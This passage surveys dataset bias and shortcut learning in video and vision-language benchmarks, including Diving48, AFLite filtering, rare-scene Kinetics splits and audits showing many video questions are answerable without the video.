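Li and colleagues therefore also built a new dataset, Diving48, with 18,404 clips of 48 kinds of dive from recordings of major diving competitions. A dive's class depends on the take-off, the somersaults, the twists and the position of the body in flight, and some classes differ in only one of these. Classes 16 and 18, for example, differ only in the number of somersaults. Nearly every clip shows a diving board, a pool and some spectators, so the setting should not reveal the class. Paid online workers labelled the clips by copying the information board that appears before each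 dive.

Li and colleagues tested whether the dataset requires attention to movement by training C3D, a network whose filters span several frames, on clips of different lengths. Its accuracy rose from 11.51% with 8 frames to 16.43% with 16, 21.01% with 32 and 27.60% with 64. They conclude that a network has to follow the dive over time to do well. That is plausible, but an average clip in the dataset has 160 frames. If the 8 frames were consecutive, as is usual for C3D, they covered only a twentieth of the dive and might have missed the twist. Shuffling the 64 frames would have been a better test, because the network would have received the same frames without their order.

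Still images were also of some use. TSN reached 16.77% accuracy from ordinary frames, eight times the 2.1% expected from guessing. This does not necessarily mean that TSN used a shortcut, because a tucked or straight body is visible in a single frame.

#### Appearance cues

Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues (2021), in *Recur, Attend or Convolve?*, looked for shortcuts by covering each diver with a plain rectangle. They trained three kinds of network on the original clips and tested them on the covered ones. Two networks that were right on 50% of ordinary clips still scored about 7% and 10% on the covered clips. The networks therefore seem to have learned something from the surroundings, even though every class takes place at a pool. However, the rectangle follows the diver, so its path and changing shape may reveal part of the dive. A fixed rectangle covering the whole flight would have removed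 this information.

Broomé and colleagues also criticise how Li and colleagues split the data. Clips from the same competition appear in both the training and test sets, a choice meant to prevent bias towards particular competitions. But if some dives are more common at one event than another, a network can use the pool to narrow down the possible dives. Putting all the clips from each venue in the same set would have prevented this.

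*MamBOA* (2026) nevertheless tests its new video network only on Diving48. It argues that the shared background eliminates spatial shortcuts, so any gain in accuracy must come from better modelling of time. The results with hidden divers are a good reason to doubt this.

#### Label quality

Wrong labels have probably distorted results on Diving48 more than the divers' surroundings have. In *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report that the same network scored 25.5% with the original labels and 53.9% with a revised set. C3D's low score of 27.60% in 2018 was therefore partly due to bad labels, and not only to how poorly the network followed the dives.

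Bad labels also make a dataset look less biased than it is. If a third of the labels were random, static features that determined the true class perfectly would predict only about 67% of the recorded labels. Li and colleagues measured Diving48's low static bias with the original labels, so the bias is worth measuring again with the revised ones.

Specialised networks now do very well on this dataset. *OmniEncoder* (2026) reports 90.8% for its own network, compared with 4.94% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 6.86% for Qwen3.5-Omni, two general models that accept video. The comparison probably understates what the general models perceive, because a network trained on labelled dives also learns what the 48 classes are.

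### AFLite: removing the most predictable examples

Diving48 required a new collection. AFLite, by Le Bras and colleagues, instead removes examples from an existing dataset, and nobody has to name the shortcut first. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data, such as 10%, and set that part aside. Use the model to extract features φ from the remaining examples.
2. Split these examples at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier on the features in one part and use it to predict the labels in the other. Do this for many random splits.
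3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, but none whose score is below a threshold τ.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples, until fewer than k of them reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

For the red and green digits, with colour as the only feature, the classifier trained on each split learns that red means three and green means eight. The 950 bias-aligned images therefore score 1, and the 50 bias-conflicting ones score 0. If k is 100 and τ is 0.75, AFLite removes 100 bias-aligned images in each of nine rounds, which leaves 50 of each kind. Colour then no longer predicts the digit, so the scores fall to around 0.5 and the procedure stops.

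A larger k can reintroduce the bias. If k were 400, two rounds would leave 150 bias-aligned images, three times as many as the bias-conflicting ones. The third round would remove all 150, and colour would again predict every digit, with the colours swapped. Scoring the examples again after each small removal prevents this.

AFLite scores each example using only classifiers that were not trained on it. This protects against a weakness in REPAIR, whose bias estimator is trained on the same examples whose loss it measures. With thousands of features, the estimator can memorise an unusual clip, which lowers the clip's loss and therefore its weight, even though the other clips do not make it predictable. However, REPAIR can raise a weight again later, whereas AFLite never restores an example it has removed. AFLite's scores also do not reflect how confident each prediction was.

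#### Results on language and images

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, using features from three language models: the older ESIM and the stronger BERT and RoBERTa. They then trained and tested models on each filtered version. The human scores are based on judgements by SNLI's own annotators.

| Data | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
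| Filtered with ESIM features | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Filtered with BERT features | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa features | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

The strongest filter lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 30 percentage points and human accuracy by 10. It kept only 92,000 of the 550,000 training pairs, but RoBERTa still reached 88.3% when trained on a random selection of that size, so the smaller training set explains little of the fall. Filtering in repeated rounds also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy more than a single pass did. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable examples in one pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%.

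The filtered data still contained shortcuts. A RoBERTa model given only the second sentence of each pair scored 48.5%, down from 72.0% but well above the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels.

Models trained on filtered examples sometimes scored higher than models trained on random ones, as on ImageNet-A. For SNLI, the clearest gain was on HANS, a test with many pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. On one group of these pairs, RoBERTa scored 94.1% after training on 182,000 filtered examples, 88.4% after training on all of SNLI and 56.6% after training on 182,000 random examples. The right answer for every pair in this group is that the second sentence does not follow, so a model could also score higher simply by giving that answer more often. On questions that need general knowledge, training on the random examples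 gave slightly better results than training on the filtered ones.

#### Fair questions and unfair comparisons

The fall in human accuracy supports the objection that AFLite removes fair, easy questions along with the biased ones. If AFLite had removed only examples that a model can solve with a shortcut, people who do not use the shortcut should have found the rest about as easy as before. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that future methods should take human accuracy into account.

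Filtering also penalises the model that supplies the features. When Le Bras and colleagues switched from BERT's features to RoBERTa's, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by another 8.8 points, BERT's by 4.8 and ESIM's by 2.3. A filter removes the examples that its own model classifies easily, including those it has genuinely learned to solve. Phang and colleagues found the same effect, and also found that the ranking of models becomes less stable as the filter model gets stronger. They saw signs of this penalty in datasets for which people wrote new questions to fool a particular model.

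A filtered benchmark is useful for showing that a high score was partly due to easy examples, but it is much less suitable for ranking models, especially if one of them is related to the model used for filtering.

### Putting actions in rare scenes

Duan and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting video clips based on their scenes, regardless of how difficult the clips are for a model. They used a network trained to recognise places to give each Kinetics video a scene label. Within each of 200 actions, they put the videos with the rarest scenes into the test set and drew the training set from those with more common scenes, such as rope bridges for abseiling. No action appears with the same scene in both sets. The training set contains 80,000 videos and the test set 10,236.

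To check the split, they calculated the normalised mutual information between the action labels and the scene labels:

| Set | Rare-scene split | Random selection of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Test | 0.374 | 0.488 |

The figures are comparable within each row but not between rows. The two random selections come from the same videos, yet the smaller one scores 0.488 and the larger 0.397. With 200 actions and up to 365 scenes, there are up to 73,000 possible combinations, so 10,236 videos leave most of them empty, and these chance gaps raise the measured mutual information. Relative to random selection, the split raised the link between action and scene by 0.069 in the training set and lowered it by 0.114 in the test set. The training set is deliberately more biased than usual, which makes the test harder.

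TSN's accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary Kinetics test videos and 53.7% on those with rare scenes. A network with filters that span several frames fell by about the same amount, from 75.1% to 51.9%. Some of the drop may instead come from videos that are difficult for any network, because the place network can mislabel a dark or close-up video as a rare scene.

A second test set is less open to this objection. Duan and colleagues searched YouTube for unusual combinations, such as ice skating on a clear lake or eating watermelon on a farm, and checked the results by hand. Their test set, ARAS, has about ten clips for each of 104 actions. Many of the other Kinetics actions, such as snowmobiling, allow little choice of scene. On the 64 actions that ARAS shares with the automatic rare-scene split, TSN scored 55.8%, close to its score on that split. This agreement makes it more likely that unfamiliar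 scenes are the main cause of the loss in accuracy.

Duan and colleagues added about 1.1 million web images to TSN's training set, which raised its accuracy on the ARAS clips from 55.8% to 65.5%. Adding only a random third of the images raised it to 64.1%, and adding only the third with the rarest scenes raised it to 68.3%. Choosing examples that weaken the link between scene and action was thus more effective than adding three times as many without selection.

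### Training on the test set

Many current benchmarks ask a model questions about an image or a video, and the wording of a question can be a shortcut too. The usual check is a blind test, in which the model gets the question and the answer options but no picture. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that this check misses patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark itself. In VSI-Bench, which asks about the objects and layout of rooms in videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, a similar benchmark that uses images, some questions ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one. A model that has not seen the answers starts without this information,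 but it can learn such patterns from training data made with the same question templates.

Their audit looks for these patterns by cross-validation, much as AFLite does. They randomly divide the benchmark's questions into five parts and train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of them. They then test the model on the fifth part, and repeat the process until every question has been held out once. A question's bias score, s(x), is the probability that the model gives to the correct option or, if the answer is numerical, a measure of how close the model's answer is. This score differs from REPAIR's bias score B, which describes a whole dataset rather than a single question. In terms of representation bias, φ is a function that keeps the text and discards the picture.

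The average of s(x) still includes what the language model knew beforehand, so Brown and colleagues subtract its score before training:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains were calculated before rounding.) Comparing VSI-Bench with MMStar shows why the extra training is useful. MMStar contains questions chosen to require the image, and Qwen2-7B does about as badly on VSI-Bench as on MMStar in an ordinary blind test. Only the extra training reveals that many VSI-Bench questions follow a pattern.

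MMMU, a collection of exam questions with images, serves as a control because it does not use templates. The training hardly helped on MMMU, although this result depends somewhat on the measure. Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the average probability of the correct answer did not rise. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably by using knowledge from its earlier training. Using that knowledge is a shortcut in a test of vision, but it is not a pattern in the test set.

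A second version of the audit uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with hand-designed features for each type of question. It trains in seconds and shows which features matter. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of the predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers, for example, are all about the same size, so the video adds little information.

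#### Pruning the questions

Brown and colleagues then removed the questions with the highest bias scores, using a method they call iterative bias pruning. It removes a batch of questions, recalculates the scores and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no score exceeds a threshold. To judge the result, they used LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on 10,000 extra questions made with the VSI-Bench templates. On the full benchmark, it scored 57.1 with the video and 44.7 without, a gap of 12.4.

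| Questions removed from VSI-Bench | Gap between scores with and without video |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4 |
| 54%, by hand-written rules | 16.7 |
| 54%, by iterative pruning within each type of question | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54%, at random | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| 19.5%, by iterative pruning within each answer format | 12.4 |
| 19.5%, at random | 12.2 |

The gap between the model's scores with and without the video is better evidence of reduced bias than the blind (no-video) score alone, because removing the questions that a text-only model finds easy will almost certainly lower the blind score. The hand-written rules worked best and produced VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version that Brown and colleagues released, on which the model scored 48.7 with the video and 32.0 without. Automatic pruning helped less, and hardly at all when it removed only a fifth of the questions.

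The released version keeps 2,362 of 5,130 questions, but pruning changed the mix considerably. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The rules also remove questions about objects close to the average size for their kind. The remaining objects tend to be unusually large or small, so a model could learn to avoid the average answer. AFLite risks the same reversal when it removes too many examples at once. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns, but they did not repeat the audit on the pruned questions.

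On MMMU, pruning behaved like random removal, as expected if the benchmark has few patterns to learn. When Brown and colleagues removed 100 questions, the gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals. But that model's gap had barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either, so it might have stayed about the same on MMMU even if pruning had worked. They therefore call the control weak.

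### Video questions that need no video

Recent audits suggest that models can answer many questions in video benchmarks from very little of the video. *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (2025) gave GPT-4o only the middle frame of each video, without sound, and counted a question as solved if the model answered correctly in two separate runs. GPT-4o solved about 80% of TempCompass, a benchmark of temporal understanding, but only 4% of WorldSense. Some of these correct answers will be guesses, because a model that prefers one option will often choose it in both runs.

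Often the single frame is not needed either. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models only the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks:

| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

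They conclude that models can answer 40 to 60% of the questions from text alone, but this is somewhat too high because it includes lucky guesses. If Gemini-3.1-Pro can answer a share p of the VideoMME questions from text alone and guesses among four options on the rest, then p + (1 − p)/4 = 0.582, so p is about 44%. The same calculation gives about 29% for GPT-4o.

The increase from 29% to 44% matters more than the exact level. The designers of VideoMME had removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Later models contain more knowledge and are better at eliminating implausible options, so the filter is out of date. In one training question that Zhang and colleagues quote, the options for where somebody pours cooking oil are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok.

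They also applied a text-only filter to training data. Training a model on only the 69% of examples that GPT-5-mini could not answer from the text improved its video scores by up to 6.2 points compared with training on the full set.

On some benchmarks, models do about as well without the video. On *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), the four models with the best text-only scores reached between 82% and 85%, and adding frames changed their scores by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. One reason is that some questions ask what a caregiver should do in principle. Qwen3-VL-32B answered every question about clinical safety correctly without seeing the video.

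*MIRAGE* (2026) proposes removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This treats the models alike but discards many questions. If five models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 76% of the questions, so the procedure would remove that share of a benchmark even if it had no shortcuts. Adding a sixth model would also change which questions remain, which makes scores from different comparisons hard to relate.

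#### An audit of 115 video benchmarks

In the broadest audit so far, *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks with five levels of limited input: the answer options alone, the options with the question, other questions from the same benchmark, a single frame or captions, and frames that were shuffled or came from only a tenth of the video. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best result is within five percentage points of the score of a reference model that sees the ordered video.

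| First level at which the benchmark breaks | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Answer options alone | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other questions from the benchmark | 5 |
| One frame, or captions | 27 |
| Shuffled or partial video | 15 |
| None | 38 |

On 51 video benchmarks, shuffling the frames preserved a median of 96% of a model's accuracy. The order of events therefore hardly matters on a typical video benchmark, which is the problem Li and colleagues raised in 2018. A single frame beat the text alone by a median of only 3.3 points. Many of the questions that models seem to solve from one frame may be answerable from the text alone.

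A benchmark can also break because it is too difficult. If guessing gives 25% and the reference model scores only 29%, the benchmark breaks at the first level even if its options contain no clues to the answer. Song and colleagues note that this affects many of the 17 benchmarks that break on the options alone. Difficulty does not explain most of the 13 that break on the question text, because the reference model usually scores far above chance on them.

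Song and colleagues also report that newer benchmarks break earlier. Of those released in 2025 and 2026, 34% break before the model sees any part of the video, compared with 19% of older ones. Only 26 of the benchmarks are older, so the overall difference could be due to chance. The contrast is sharper for the 18 breaks caused by the question text or by other questions, 17 of which are in newer benchmarks. Song and colleagues suggest that designers now often use language models to write the questions, which may make the answers easier to infer from the text.

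The 840 hardest questions that survived the filters became a new benchmark, also called Video-Index. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with the video and 21.3% without it. Human volunteers scored 55.0%, and GPT-6 Astra, which could use tools to search and enlarge frames, scored 79.3%, so a test that resists shortcuts can still be solvable.

But the new benchmark is probably unfair to the model used for much of the filtering. Song and colleagues removed the questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text, the options or a single frame. Without the video, this model scores 1.4% on Video-Index, far less than guessing would give even with ten options per question. With the video, it scores 9.5%, about half the score of the best open model of similar size. Claude Opus 5 may have had an advantage, because Song and colleagues used it to verify the answers, and questions whose official answers it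 wrongly rejected would have been less likely to be kept.
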